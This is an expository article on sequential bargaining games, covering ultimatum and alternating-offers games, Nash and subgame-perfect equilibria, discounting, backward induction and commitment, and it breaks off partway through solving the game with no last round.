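# Nash equilibrium in sequential bargaining: proposals, acceptance and the division of a resource

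## What a sequential division game has to specify

A sequential division game models how two people bargain over sharing something they both want. The proposer suggests a division, and the responder accepts or refuses it. A refusal may lead to another proposal. These games are part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use them to study how a buyer and a seller, or an employer and a worker, would divide the gain from a deal if both reasoned carefully and wanted as much of it as they could get.

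Take two people, player 1 and player 2, with 100 coins to divide. Nobody can solve that problem as it stands, because the answer depends on things the sentence leaves out. Anyone who wants to solve it has to write down five of them first:

1. Who proposes, and when. Player 1 might make every offer, or the two might alternate.
2. What a refusal leads to. It may end the bargaining on the spot, or open a new round. If there are more rounds, there may or may not be a last one that both players see coming.
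3. What delay costs. Coins that arrive after ten refusals may be worth less than coins today, or each round may cost the players a fixed fee.
4. What each player gets without agreement. In the plainest case both go home with nothing. A seller with a second buyer next door has something to fall back on, which economists call an outside option.
5. What each player knows. In the simplest games both see every offer, and each knows how impatient the other is and what the other could get elsewhere. A buyer who keeps his top price to himself creates a different and harder game.

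The game must also specify what the players want. In the standard set-up, which *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) uses throughout, players care only about the share they end up with and perhaps when they get it, not about how the talks went. A player who turned down 45 coins in the first round and takes 40 in the second minds the smaller share and the wait, but is not also bothered by having backed down.

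Two players can divide 100 whole coins in 101 ways, with player 2 getting anywhere from 0 to 100. Most of the theory replaces the coins with a pie of size 1 that the players can cut at any point, because this simplifies the algebra. A share of 0.4 corresponds to 40 coins. The two versions nearly always give the same results, but the size of the smallest coin sometimes matters.

### Two standard games

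The ultimatum game has one proposal and one answer. Player 1 offers player 2 some number of the 100 coins. If she accepts, she gets that number and he keeps the rest. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Osborne (2004) presents the game in this form in *An introduction to game theory*, with each person caring only about their own money.

In the alternating-offers game, whoever refuses a proposal makes the next one. Player 1 makes the first proposal. If player 2 accepts, they divide the coins as he proposed and the game ends. If she refuses, she makes a counter-offer one round later, which he accepts or refuses. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, compare this to haggling in street markets and bazaars. In their version, players are not bound by their earlier offers, so someone who offered 40 coins may later offer 30. The number of rounds is also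 unlimited. If the players refuse each other for ever, both get nothing. Other versions stop after a fixed number of rounds.

### Strategies and equilibria

A history is any sequence of offers and answers that the game could produce. A strategy specifies what a player does after every history at which it is that player's turn, including histories that never occur.

In the ultimatum game, player 1's strategy is a single number, his offer. Player 2's strategy is a list of 101 yes-or-no answers, one for each offer player 1 could make, even though he will make only one. She therefore has 2^101 strategies, more than 10^30. Most of them are odd, such as accepting 30 coins and 50 coins but refusing 40. Most of the useful ones can be described by an acceptance threshold, the smallest share that the responder will accept. For example, a responder with a threshold of 30 accepts 30 coins or more and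 refuses anything less.

When offers alternate, a strategy has to specify both what a player proposes and how the player responds to proposals. Player 1's strategy might be to offer 45 coins whenever he proposes and to accept 45 or more whenever he responds. If player 2 accepts the first offer of 45, the rest of player 1's strategy is never used, but it is still needed. Osborne and Rubinstein explain why in discussing a different game. Before player 2 can decide whether to refuse, she has to think about what player 1 would do next, and the unused part of his strategy represents her belief about that.

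A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. Suppose that in the ultimatum game player 1 offers 30 of 100 coins and player 2 accepts only offers of at least 30. He keeps 70. If he offered less, she would refuse and he would get nothing, and if he offered more, he would keep less. She gets 30, and would get nothing if she refused. Changing her response to any other offer would not affect her payoff, because he does not make that offer. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If he offered 40 and she kept the same threshold, the pair would not be an equilibrium, because he could gain 10 coins by lowering his offer to 30.

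There is something wrong with the first pair all the same. Player 2's threshold keeps player 1 from offering 20, but if he did offer 20, refusing would cost her 20 coins and win her nothing. Her threat is empty. It survives the test for Nash equilibrium only because that test looks at the strategies from the start of the game, and from there the threat never has to be carried out. (The same trick works for any other number, so the ultimatum game has a great many Nash equilibria.)

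Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter and rules out such threats. It requires the pair of strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach. In the ultimatum game, this means that player 2's answer must be her best one after every possible offer, including offers that player 1 does not make. A threshold of 30 fails this test, while a threshold of 1 coin passes because one coin is better than none and she gets nothing from an offer of 0 whether or not she accepts it. Against a threshold of 1, player 1 does best to offer 1 and keep 99.

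### What a later coin is worth

The third entry on the list is expressed as a number called the discount factor, written δ. It is the value today of one unit received one round later, and it lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, 100 coins in the next round are worth 90 coins now, and 100 coins two rounds away are worth 81. A patient player has a δ close to 1. When the players differ, δ1 is player 1's discount factor and δ2 is player 2's. If δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.5, then 60 coins one round from now are worth 54 to player 1 but only 30 to player 2, so player 2 has much more reason to settle today.

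With discounting, refusing an offer delays a player's share and so reduces its value. A player's continuation value is what that player expects to get if the current proposal is refused, discounted to today. If player 2 has a δ of 0.9 and is confident of getting 50 coins in the next round, her continuation value is 45, so she should accept 46 coins today and refuse 44. Nearly every solution in this subject rests on comparing the offer with the continuation value at each point where a player has to respond.

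A player's discount factor δ depends on the length of a round, so it differs between daily and yearly offers. The discount rate r is the speed at which value is lost over time, whatever the timetable. If Δ is the time between offers, then δ = e^(−rΔ), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, 100 coins received one round later are worth about 90.5 coins today if a round lasts a year, and about 99.2 if it lasts a month. The second value is higher because the wait is shorter, not because the player is more patient.

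Delay can also cost a flat fee. With a fee of 2 coins a round, 50 coins after three refusals are worth 44, whereas with δ = 0.9 they are worth about 36. Discounting takes more from a larger share, while the flat fee stays the same. Binmore and colleagues treat both kinds of cost, which lead to quite different divisions.

A sequential division game has to specify how the players value delay, because this can change the outcome. Osborne and Rubinstein consider a game in which only player 1 makes offers and there is no last round. If player 2 doesn't mind waiting, she can credibly insist on 60 coins, or on any other number. If she discounts later coins even slightly, she would rather take a little under 60 now than 60 in the next round. Player 1 knows this, and the same reasoning then applies to the lower figure. With such discounting, player 1 gets everything in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

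### From "indeterminate" to an answer

For a long time economists doubted that the problem had a definite answer. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth considered two people who trade only with each other. He argued that they will keep revising a contract as long as a change helps one without hurting the other, and will stop at what he called a settlement, a contract that they cannot both agree to vary. But there can be many settlements. When Robinson Crusoe hires Friday, they range from the contract that leaves Friday no better off than he would be without one to the contract that does the same to Crusoe, and the two men prefer opposite ends of the range. Similarly, every division that hands out all 100 coins is a settlement, whether it is 99 to 1 or 50 to 50.

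Edgeworth summarized the result as "Contract without competition is indeterminate." Competition among many traders would narrow the range of possible settlements, but an isolated pair has no competitors. In a market where each master can hire only one servant, he thought, the terms would depend on "higgling dodges and designing obstinacy". He wanted an arbitrator to choose the settlement with the greatest total happiness. That rule would not determine how to divide the coins if both players value every coin alike, because every division then gives the same total.

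For years, according to Binmore and colleagues, economists tended to attribute the outcome of bargaining to a vague "bargaining ability". In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern game theory, still attributed it to psychological traits outside their model. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, date the formal theory of bargaining from Nash's work, which he published in two papers in 1950 and 1953. Nash removed differences in ability by assuming two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill. The division then depended on their preferences, including their attitudes to risk, and on what each would get if they failed to agree. He set out axioms that any sensible division should meet, including that the players leave no possible gains unclaimed and that players in identical positions get identical shares. Only one rule for choosing a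 division satisfies all his axioms.

That rule is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they get without agreement. For two players who value each coin alike and get nothing otherwise, it is 50 coins each, because 50 × 50 = 2,500 is the largest possible product (a 60 to 40 split gives 2,400). The Nash bargaining solution is easily confused with Nash equilibrium, but it is a division, defined without offers or refusals, whereas a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in a particular game. In the ultimatum game, for example, it is a Nash equilibrium for the proposer to offer 30 coins and the responder to accept only offers of 30 or more, which divides the coins 70 to 30.

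In 1953 Nash described the axiomatic approach and the study of actual moves as complementary, while admitting that "one cannot represent all possible bargaining devices as moves". The Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl was the first to analyse the game in which players alternate offers, in work published from 1967 and most fully in a 1972 book. When the game had a last round, he solved it by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back to the first. When it had none, he assumed that at some point one player would prefer to give in whatever might happen afterwards, and worked back from that point.

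Specifying the offers does not by itself determine the division. Suppose player 1 could bind himself to hold out for 60 coins. Player 2 could then do no better than take 40, and the pair would be in a Nash equilibrium. The same holds if he binds himself to 90 or to 10, so the division is indeterminate, as it was for Edgeworth. Binmore and colleagues, like Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied threats and promises, doubt that people can often bind themselves like this. If a player calls an offer final, the other can ignore him unless he would want to walk away once she had refused. This is why theorists use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which the German economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. In 1982 the Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein applied it to alternating offers with no last round and, under fairly mild conditions on how the players value time, found exactly one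 equilibrium.

Rubinstein began that 1982 article by separating three questions: what two parties will agree on if both behave rationally, what people agree on in practice, and what agreement would be just. He addressed the first. Binmore and colleagues draw a similar boundary, leaving aside how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute, which was Edgeworth's concern, and how a person might become a better bargainer. The distinction matters in the ultimatum game, where keeping 99 coins and offering 1 answers the question about rational players. Experiments are needed to find out whether real proposers make that offer, and thinking it unfair does not show a mistake in the reasoning.

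## Finding the Nash equilibria

To check whether a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, we write out both strategies in full and work out what each player gets. We then find the most player 1 could get by switching to any other strategy while player 2's stays fixed, and do the same for player 2. The pair is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by switching. Because only one player switches at a time, a pair can be an equilibrium even when a joint change would make both players better off.

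### The ultimatum game with ten coins

With ten coins, player 1 has 11 strategies, the offers from 0 to 10. Player 2 has 2^11 = 2,048 strategies, one for each way of accepting or rejecting the 11 possible offers.

Offering 30 of 100 coins to a player who accepts 30 or more is a Nash equilibrium. With ten coins, so is offering any whole number k to a player who accepts k or more. A smaller offer would bring player 1 nothing, a larger one would leave him with less, and player 2 would get nothing by refusing. Every one of the 11 divisions is a Nash equilibrium outcome, even the one in which player 1 gives away all ten coins, because no other offer would bring him anything against a threshold of 10. Osborne sets the version with perfectly divisible money as an exercise, and the same argument shows that any share of the money can be the equilibrium offer.

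The players may also fail to agree in equilibrium. If player 1 offers nothing and player 2 refuses every offer, both get nothing, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Osborne and Rubinstein find this equilibrium in a game with only two units to divide. The offer must be zero, because if player 1 offered 3 coins and player 2 refused every offer, player 2 could gain 3 coins by accepting.

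Leaving aside strategies in which a player chooses at random, 2,049 of the 22,528 possible pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria. If the players agree on k, player 2 must accept k and refuse every smaller offer, because otherwise player 1 would offer less. She can accept or refuse any larger offer, since he would never want to make one. That gives her 2^(10−k) strategies for each k, and 2,047 equilibria with agreement in total. In the other two, the players fail to agree. He offers 0, and she refuses everything from 0 to 9 and either accepts or refuses 10. The equilibria produce only 12 outcomes, the 11 divisions and the failure to agree. Player 2 never refuses the offer player 1 actually makes in equilibrium if it is one coin or more.

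### Alternating offers with no deadline

In the alternating-offers game, each player has infinitely many strategies, so nobody can check them one at a time. To confirm a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to find an upper limit on what each player could get from any strategy, given the other player's strategy, and show that the player already gets that much.

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, gives strategies that make Nash equilibria easy to find. Take any division of a pie of size 1, with y for player 1 and 1 − y for player 2. Each player proposes that division whatever has happened before, and accepts an offer only if it is at least their share in that division. Player 1 proposes the division in the first round and player 2 accepts it, so they lose nothing to delay.

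To see that this is a Nash equilibrium, hold player 2's strategy fixed. She accepts only proposals that give her at least 1 − y, and her own proposals always give player 1 exactly y. He can therefore never get a share larger than y, and a share of y in a later round is worth no more than y today. If they never agree, he gets nothing. He already gets y in the first round, so no other strategy can do better. The argument for player 2 is the same with the shares exchanged. Player 1 never offers her more than 1 − y and never accepts less than y, so she can do no better than accept 1 − y at once.

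This proof works for every y from 0 to 1 and for any discount factors, so every division can be the outcome of an immediate agreement. For example, suppose player 1 has a δ of 0.99 and hardly minds waiting, while player 2 has a δ of 0.1 and loses nine-tenths of the value with each refusal. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 gets 90 coins out of 100 in the first round, and another in which she gets 10.

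### Agreement that comes late

Nash equilibria can also waste part of what the players are dividing. Suppose they share 100 coins and each has a δ of 0.9. In rounds 1 and 2 of one equilibrium, the proposer offers nothing and the responder refuses every offer. From round 3 on, whatever happened earlier, the proposer offers 50 and the responder accepts 50 or more. The players therefore split the coins equally in round 3. By then, each player's 50 coins are worth only as much as 40.5 coins received in round 1, so the delay loses them 19 coins' worth of value in total.

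Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Player 2 refuses anything player 1 offers in round 1. In round 2 he could accept her offer, but it gives him nothing. From round 3 on he can never get more than 50 coins, and he gets them as early as her strategy allows. Player 2 is in the same position, since before round 3 she could only accept an offer of nothing in round 1 or make an offer in round 2 that he would refuse.

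The same construction works for rounds other than 3 and divisions other than the equal split. The players refuse every proposal until the chosen round and then switch to Ray's strategies for the chosen division. If they never switch, they never agree, and that is also a Nash equilibrium. So every outcome the rules allow, whether a division in some round or perpetual disagreement, can result from a Nash equilibrium.

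### Why so many pairs pass

The players in the last example could have avoided the loss. In round 1, player 1 could offer 45 coins to player 2 and keep 55, and both would get more than 40.5. He doesn't make this offer because she would refuse it under her strategy. Her plan to refuse doesn't lower her payoff because he never makes the offer.

A Nash equilibrium can include foolish answers, such as rejecting an offer that the player would do better to accept, because the definition evaluates strategies only from the start of the game. It is as if the players gave a referee sealed instructions to follow. The referee never has to give the foolish answers because no one makes the offers that would prompt them.

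Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, connects this way of looking at games with von Neumann, who argued in 1928 that any game with moves over time can be reduced to one in which the players choose complete strategies simultaneously. Nash then defined his equilibrium for games in that reduced form. According to Myerson, the reduction tends to suppress questions about information and timing, which can be crucial in bargaining.

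Osborne and Rubinstein show the same problem in a market with one established firm, which a second firm is deciding whether to enter. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 1 and the established firm gets 5. If it enters, the established firm can cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. One Nash equilibrium is for the newcomer to stay out because the established firm plans to fight. But if the newcomer did enter, the established firm would get 0 by fighting and 2 by cooperating. Osborne and Rubinstein consider this equilibrium reasonable if the established firm has to commit to its response in advance. If it can reconsider, the newcomer has no reason to believe the threat.

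An acceptance threshold can involve the same kind of empty threat, depending on what follows a refusal. In the ultimatum game nothing follows, so player 2 never gains by refusing a positive offer. When offers alternate, a refusal leads to another round, which may be worth waiting for. Suppose δ is 0.9 again and the players use Ray's strategies for a division that gives player 1 40 coins and player 2 60. Player 2's strategy refuses anything below 60. But player 1 would accept her proposal of 60 in the next round, so her continuation value is 0.9 × 60 = 54. She would lose a coin by refusing 55, so that part of her threat is empty, but she would be right to refuse 50.

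In general, a player who expects to get x in the next round should accept anything slightly above δx today. A threat to refuse an offer is credible if the offer is below δx but empty if it is between δx and x. The range of empty threats shrinks as the players become more patient (with a δ of 0.99, it runs from 59.4 to 60 in the example), but it disappears only if x is zero. The two players' shares add up to the whole pie, so they cannot both be zero. Whatever division Ray's strategies fix, at least one player is making an empty threat, so none of these equilibria is subgame perfect.

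Player 2's threshold should not necessarily be 54, because player 1 is also refusing offers that he should accept. He expects 40 coins, so when she proposes in round 2 he should accept anything above 36. She could then keep almost 64 coins in that round instead of 60, which would be worth almost 57.6 today. Correcting one player's threshold changes what the other can expect, so the right thresholds have to be worked out together. Backward induction does this in games with a last round.

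### Binding oneself to a threshold

A threat is no longer empty if the player who makes it cannot back down. Schelling (1956) based his account of bargaining on this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He considered negotiations in which both sides would prefer any of a range of outcomes to no agreement. Whichever outcome they choose, at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it, so logic alone does not determine where they settle. He thought people often resolve this by deliberately and irreversibly giving up some of their own freedom to choose.

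One of his examples is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, but who wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He does this because a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer would not believe him if he merely said that $16,000 was his limit. At a price of $17,000 he would gain $3,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. The same is true at every price above $16,000, because he would gain less than $4,000 from the house. If the seller can see all this, the best he can do is sell for $16,000.

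Player 2 could use the same method in the ultimatum game with ten coins. Suppose she bets a friend 6 coins that she will not accept an offer below 6. Accepting 5 would now leave her one coin worse off than refusing, so player 1 does best to offer 6. A bet of only 2 coins would be too small, because she would still gain by accepting 3. Player 1 would then offer 3 or less, leaving her with at most 1 coin after she paid her friend. A real commitment changes what a player gets by accepting or refusing, so the description of the game should include it as a separate move. With the 6-coin bet in place, a threshold of 6 is her best response to every offer, and subgame-perfect equilibrium no longer rules it out.

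Such commitments are often hard to make. The seller of the house could find the third party and offer him a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. The bet works only if the third party is hard to reach or will not renegotiate. Schelling also gives examples without bets. A buyer can send an agent authorized to pay no more than $16,000 when the directors who could raise the limit will not meet for months. Union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60 can stir up their members until the officials could not accept less than $2 even if they wanted to. In both cases the negotiator gets a better deal by having less authority.

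If commitments were easy to make, bargaining would become a race to commit first. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer there gets what he asks for, because the other person can only take it or leave it. But if the two bargain by letter, each may sign a commitment before the other's arrives. If both have committed to accept no fewer than 6 of 10 coins, they cannot agree, though either would have been better off settling for 4.

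Years later, Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea had come to him as a graduate student, from reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book but not the book itself. The idea went on to influence game theory. Myerson notes that Selten, a year before he introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium, wrote that the usual theory of cooperative games had assumed away Schelling's questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises.

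### What the Nash test rules out

In a Nash equilibrium, each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the other player does. A player who was getting less would switch to the strategy that guarantees that amount. For example, if player 2 received 3 coins whenever she refused in the ultimatum game, no equilibrium could give her 2. In the plain versions of both games, however, neither player can guarantee more than zero, because the other might refuse every offer, so this condition rules out no division.

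Myerson gives a more general reason for using Nash equilibrium. If everyone expected the players to behave in a way that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would prefer to do something else, so the expectation would be self-defeating. This is a strong argument when a game has one equilibrium, but when there are many it gives no reason to expect one over another. Schelling argued that the players' surroundings or history may draw their attention to one equilibrium, and that expecting it is then enough to make them play it. Two people from a place where everybody splits things equally may both expect 5 coins each, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. They may also never discover that a refusal of 4 would have been an empty threat, since nobody offers 4. Elsewhere the custom might be 7 and 3, which would be just as stable, and the payoffs cannot explain the difference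 because they are the same in both places.

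## Solving a game with a last round

If both players know that bargaining will stop after a fixed number of rounds, the last round is an ultimatum game. Once they have solved it, they know what a refusal in the round before would lead to. Backward induction uses this to solve the whole game from the end:

1. Find out who proposes in the last round. The responder there gets nothing by refusing, so the proposer keeps everything.
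2. Go back one round. Anyone who refuses in this round will propose in the next, so the responder knows how much refusing would bring. Multiply that amount by the responder's own discount factor to get the continuation value.
3. Offer the responder exactly that value. The proposer keeps the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier round, up to the first.

Suppose two players have three rounds to divide 100 coins, which they can cut as finely as they like, and both have a discount factor δ of 0.9. Player 1 proposes in rounds 1 and 3. In round 3 he would keep all 100 coins. In round 2 he would therefore refuse anything below 0.9 × 100 = 90, so player 2 would offer him 90 and keep 10. In round 1, waiting for round 2 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her. He offers her 9 coins and keeps 91, she accepts, and the game ends in round 1.

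The players' strategies still cover those rounds. Player 1 offers 9 in round 1, accepts 90 or more in round 2, and offers nothing in round 3. Player 2 accepts 9 or more in round 1, offers 90 in round 2, and accepts anything in round 3. Neither can gain by doing something else at any point. If player 1 offered only 8 coins in round 1, for example, player 2 would refuse and offer him 90 in round 2. That is worth 81 to him today, 10 less than the 91 he keeps by offering 9.

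Delaying by a round destroys 10 coins of value. Player 2 gets the equivalent of 9 coins whether she accepts or refuses, so player 1 keeps all 10 coins saved by settling at once. The proposer in every round therefore wants to make an offer that the responder will accept.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that in a game that must end, a pair of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if backward induction can produce it. They also show that if no player can gain by changing a single offer or answer and then returning to the original strategy, no more complicated change will help either. Backward induction needs a best action to exist at every point, which is not obvious when the players can divide the pie in any proportion.

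### Why an indifferent responder accepts

When player 1 offers exactly 9 coins, player 2 does equally well by accepting or refusing. Suppose she accepted anything above 9 but refused 9 itself. Player 1 would then want to offer slightly more than 9, but whatever he offered, a smaller amount still above 9 would also be accepted and leave him with more. He would have no best offer, so the pair of strategies could not be an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, then, player 2 accepts 9. The same argument explains why a responder in the last round accepts an offer of zero.

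The argument breaks down with whole coins because offers can't change by less than one coin. Osborne and Rubinstein show that the ultimatum game then has two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one, the responder accepts only offers of at least one coin, and the proposer offers one. In the other, she accepts every offer, and the proposer offers nothing. With 100 coins the two outcomes differ by only one coin, but with two coins the first equilibrium gives an equal split. In the three-round game with whole coins, player 2 gets either 9 or 10, depending on what the players do when they are indifferent. When there is no last round, units that are large compared with the loss from a round's delay can widen the range of equilibrium outcomes far more.

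### The first proposer's share

Nobody has to redo this calculation for every length of game. Write v(n) for the share that the first proposer gets in a game with n rounds, when both players have the same δ. In a one-round game the first proposer takes everything, so v(1) = 1. In a longer game, a responder who refuses becomes the first proposer in a game with n − 1 rounds and gets v(n − 1) of the pie one round later. Today that is worth δ·v(n − 1), which is what the proposer has to offer. So

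v(n) = 1 − δ·v(n − 1).

Applying this rule repeatedly gives 1 − δ for two rounds, 1 − δ + δ² for three, and in general

v(n) = 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … + (−δ)^(n−1).

Multiplying the sum by 1 + δ cancels every term except the first and the last, which leaves

v(n) = (1 − (−δ)^n) / (1 + δ).

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes chapter *Application* proves the result for even numbers of rounds by mathematical induction, and the University of Waterloo's *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)* derives the sum for odd numbers. The table gives the first proposer's share for two values of δ.

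| Rounds | Who proposes last | Share if δ = 0.9 | Share if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first proposer | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | other player | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | first proposer | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 4 | other player | 0.181 | 0.625 |
| 5 | first proposer | 0.837 | 0.688 |
| 6 | other player | 0.247 | 0.656 |
| 7 | first proposer | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 8 | other player | 0.300 | 0.664 |
| 20 | other player | 0.462 | 0.667 |
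| 21 | first proposer | 0.584 | 0.667 |

The first proposer's share alternates between rising and falling because each extra round gives the last proposal to the other player. It converges to 1/(1 + δ), from above when the number of rounds is odd and from below when it is even. This limit, about 0.526 for a δ of 0.9 and 0.667 for a δ of 0.5, is also the first proposer's share when there is no deadline. Each added round multiplies the remaining gap by δ, so the share converges faster when players are less patient. It comes within 0.01 of the limit with 7 rounds if δ is 0.5, but takes 38 if δ is 0.9.

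Rasmusen (1999), in *Bargaining*, works through the same numbers for the player who proposes last. When δ is 0.9, that player gets 1 in a one-round game, 0.9 with two rounds, 0.91 with three and 0.819 with four. He does slightly better when he also makes the first offer, but his share in those games falls as the number of rounds grows.

### The advantage of proposing last

Without discounting, the last proposer gets everything, however many rounds there are. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by noting that the last proposer can refuse every offer and demand the whole pie each time, and the other player will give in in the last round. Since waiting doesn't shrink the pie, no equilibrium can give the last proposer less. The other player may give in sooner, so there are many equilibria, but they all lead to the same division.

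Discounting weakens this advantage, as the three-round game shows. In today's coins, the total is worth 100 in round 1, 90 in round 2, 81 in round 3 and nothing after that. A refusal therefore destroys 10 coins in round 1, 9 in round 2 and 81 in round 3. Player 1, who proposes in rounds 1 and 3, gets 10 + 81 = 91, and player 2, who proposes in round 2, gets 9. In every game of this kind with a common δ, each player gets the total value that refusals of their own proposals would destroy.

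If the last offer is refused, whatever is left of the pie is lost. When δ is high, most of the pie is still left in the last round, so the last proposer has a strong position. With a δ of 0.9, a player who proposes last but not first gets slightly more than half of the pie even in a game of 28 rounds. With a δ of 0.1, only a tenth of the value survives to the second round of a two-round game, so the first proposer keeps 90 coins out of 100.

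The effect of extra rounds depends on whether they push the deadline back or only fit more offers in before it. Suppose the players must divide 100 coins within a week, and a coin at the end of the week is worth 0.9 coins now. If they alternate offers and player 2 makes the last one, player 1 gets about 5 coins, whether the week allows two offers or 200. If player 1 makes both the first offer and the last, he gets about 97 with three offers and 95 with very many. More frequent offers don't remove the last proposer's advantage, because the coins have still lost only about a tenth of their value by the time of the last offer.

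The same advantage appears when failing to agree would leave the players with something other than nothing. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, the two sides in a lawsuit take turns proposing a settlement until the day of the trial. Suppose the judge will order the defendant to pay 100 coins, a trial will cost each side 20 coins in legal fees, and each day of talks costs each side 1 coin. If the defendant makes the last offer, the plaintiff will accept 80, which is what he would have left after a trial. If the plaintiff makes the last offer, the defendant will pay 120 to avoid the trial. Working back to the first day changes the settlement by at most one coin, so the two sides settle that day for about 80 or about 120, depending on who would make the last offer.

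This advantage disappears in one of the chapter's exercises, where a fair coin toss before each round decides who proposes. Before each toss the players are in identical positions, so each expects half of the pie. A responder who refuses can therefore expect δ/2 whenever at least one round remains. With a δ of 0.9 and 100 coins, whoever wins the first toss offers 45 and keeps 55. *Ståhl's bargaining model* (1992) extends this version to players whose payoffs need not rise in proportion to their shares. As offers become more frequent before a fixed deadline, the players' payoffs approach the Raiffa bargaining solution, another rule that selects a division without describing any offers. For two players who value each coin alike, it gives 50 each, as the Nash bargaining solution does.

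This reasoning requires both players to be sure that the last round is final. If they could keep bargaining after the responder refused the last offer, both would want to, and the responder would have no reason to accept an offer of nothing.

### Players with different discount factors

When the players differ in patience, the procedure is the same, but each step uses the responder's discount factor. Three cases show how much the details matter. In all three, player 1 proposes first and has a discount factor of δ1 = 0.6.

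- **Two rounds, δ2 = 0.4.** Player 2 would take all 100 coins in round 2. They are worth 40 to her in round 1, so player 1 offers 40.
- **Three rounds, δ2 = 0.4.** Player 1 would take all 100 coins in round 3, so player 2 would have to offer him 60 in round 2 and would keep 40. Those 40 coins are worth 16 to her in round 1, so player 1 offers 16.
- **Two rounds, δ2 = 0.6.** Player 2 would take all 100 coins in round 2. They are worth 60 to her in round 1, so player 1 offers 60.

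Player 2's equilibrium share is δ2 in the two-round game and δ2(1 − δ1) in the three-round game. When δ1 is 0.6 and δ2 is 0.4, adding the third round cuts her share from 40 to 16 per cent because she no longer makes the last proposal. Keeping two rounds but raising δ2 to 0.6 increases her share to 60 per cent, which is more than player 1 keeps. Experimenters have had students play all three games. With four rounds and the original discount factors, player 2 would propose last again, but her share would be only 25.6 per cent.

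The easiest mistake in these calculations is to use the wrong player's discount factor. In the two-round game, player 1's patience doesn't matter, because he never gets to refuse an offer and wait for a better one. *Games and Strategy TA 5* (Crosetto, 2010) states the rule that the first proposer offers exactly the other player's δ. Someone who used player 1's 0.6 in the first case would offer 60 coins to a player who would have accepted 40.

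Another mistake is to discount twice. A solver can either count coins as they stand in each round and multiply by a single δ for each step back, or convert everything into today's coins at the start, as in the sums of 100, 90 and 81 above. Both methods are sound, but mixing them causes errors. In the three-round game with a common δ of 0.9, a person might notice that player 1's 100 coins are two rounds away from the start, multiply by 0.81, and conclude that player 2 should offer him 81 in round 2. Player 1 would refuse, because in round 2 the coins are only one round away and are worth 90 to him. The University of Waterloo's notes contain a similar slip. One intermediate expression discounts player 1's share twice, which in this example would make player 2's share worth 17.1 coins instead of 9, although the next line has the right amount.

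People also misidentify who proposes last. When offers alternate, the first proposer makes the last offer if the number of rounds is odd. A three-round game has three proposals but only two counter-offers, so someone who counts the counter-offers will assign the last offer to the wrong player. In the second case, this mistake would give an offer of 40 coins instead of 16.

### Ståhl's critical period

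In his doctoral thesis, *Bargaining theory*, Ståhl (1973) asked whether the outcome of bargaining between two rational parties can be determined. He built a general computer model that could handle many kinds of bargaining situation, and a special model that he could solve analytically when the parties' profits from an agreement met certain conditions. Simple assumptions about rational behaviour then led to a single solution. He applied the model to the number of shares that one company should pay for each share of another in a merger, to two companies dividing a market, and to the effect of taxes on wage negotiations.

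Real negotiations of this kind seldom have an official last round. Ståhl instead used the point at which one player would rather give in, which Binmore and colleagues call the "critical period". His model has such a point because he assumed that the players' attitudes to time change as they bargain.

Suppose that two players can go on making offers forever, one a day, but player 2 has a debt to pay on Friday, and coins that arrive later are worth nothing to her. If player 1 proposes on Friday, she will accept anything, whatever offers might follow, so the game can be solved as if Friday were the last round. If player 1 makes the first offer on Wednesday and both players have a δ of 0.9 until Friday, the division is the same as in the three-round game, with 91 coins for player 1 and 9 for player 2.

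The method requires such a day. If player 2 instead discounted every day's wait by the same δ, no Friday would differ from any other. Whether she should accept a poor offer would depend on what she could get on Saturday, which would depend on what player 1 could get on Sunday, and so on without end, so backward induction would have no last round to start from.

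## Solving a game with no last round

Suppose two players alternate offers with no deadline, and player 1 has a discount factor of δ1 = 0.9 and player 2 has one of δ2 = 0.8. Backward induction has no last round to start from, because a refusal always leads to another round.

However, round 3 looks exactly like round 1. Player 1 proposes, the whole pie is still there, and the same endless alternation lies ahead. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, starts from this repetition. If player 1 keeps a share x when he proposes in round 1, a reasonable guess is that he would also keep x in round 3. It is then possible to work backwards from round 3 without knowing x:

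1. In round 3, player 1 would keep x.
2. In round 2, waiting for x is worth 0.9x to him, so player 2 would offer him 0.9x and keep 1 − 0.9x.
3. In round 1, waiting for that is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.9x) to her, so he offers her that much and keeps the rest, which comes to 0.2 + 0.72x.

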